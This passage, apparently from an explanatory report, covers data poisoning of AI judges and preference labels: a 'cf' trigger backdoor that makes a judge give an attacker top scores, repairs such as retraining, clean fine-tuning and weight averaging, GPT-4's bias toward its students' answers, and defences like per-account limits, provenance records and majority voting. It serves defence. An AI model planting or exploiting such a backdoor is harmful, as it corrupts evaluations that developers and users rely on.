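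The annotator's most successful attack, which used the style trigger, also lowered the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 42.5% to 23.8%. A developer who tested the judge before using it might notice this drop. Surveys like *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) now catalogue such attacks by the judge's role and the type of attack.

### Repairing a model and protecting its data

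An operator who finds false votes on a leaderboard can delete them and recalculate the scores. Nobody can simply subtract a false label's effect from a trained model, because training spreads that effect over millions or billions of parameters, where it mixes with the effects of all the other labels. The surest remedy is to delete the bad data and retrain from a copy of the model that was not trained on it.

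To retrain a model without manipulated preference labels, the developer has to go back to the copy saved before feedback training and repeat that stage, including the reward model if there is one. If the manipulated data was web pages or code, the developer usually has to start from scratch. A single training experiment for SantaCoder, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors, and the final model took twice as much computation. The developer also has to test the new version and replace the old one, and cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Any models trained on the old version's answers may need retraining too.

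Less demanding repairs try to weaken a backdoor without finding the bad data. Tong and colleagues tested three of them on the judge with the "cf" trigger and the fully controlled dataset.

| Repair | Top scores for the attacker | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 45% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 75% | 25% |
| Further training on clean data | 6% | 35% |
| Averaging with another judge | 0% | 54% |

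The last repair averages the parameters of two judges that started from the same base model, one trained to give scores and the other to compare pairs. It takes almost no computation and removed the backdoor completely, even though both judges had learned from poisoned data. Its side effects were less predictable. When the attacker had controlled only the texts and the attack had barely worked, averaging lowered the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini from 55% to 35%. The test had only 80 questions, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Tong and colleagues could check that the backdoor was gone because they knew its trigger. A developer who only suspects a backdoor could apply the same repair but could not easily confirm that it had worked.

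Trusted labels can correct a judge whose bias is already known. Li, Sun and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair from a student of GPT-4. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly picked the student's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate at which it wrongly picked the other one. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced it only to 15.6, and paraphrasing the answers raised it slightly, to 18.7, even though removing style had roughly halved leakage in the other experiment. The adjustment requires extra labelled data for calibration, and it corrects only the grades, so the student keeps whatever style it has learned.

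Preventing false labels from entering the data would be better, but these studies did not measure the drawbacks of doing so. One option is to limit how many labels each account can contribute. The fake-news attack worked with 100 examples, so a limit of five per account would force the attacker to use 20 accounts. A limit only helps if accounts are hard to get, and it discards honest feedback from the most active users.

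Developers can also record who supplied each label. If an account turns out to be dishonest, they can then delete everything it contributed before the next training run. For answers written by models, they can record which model wrote each one. Most developers do not disclose their training data, as Li, Sun and colleagues note, so someone running a benchmark often cannot tell whether the judge is related to the competitors' training data.

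Developers can also collect several labels for each pair and go by the majority. If 10% of raters always lie, the rest are always right and raters are assigned at random, single labels are wrong 10% of the time, while the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Collecting three labels triples the cost of labelling. It also doesn't protect against false votes in a private chat, where the attacker writes the prompt and is the only person who sees the answer. To get a second opinion on such a vote, the developer would have to show the conversation to another rater, which raises privacy problems when the user is honest.
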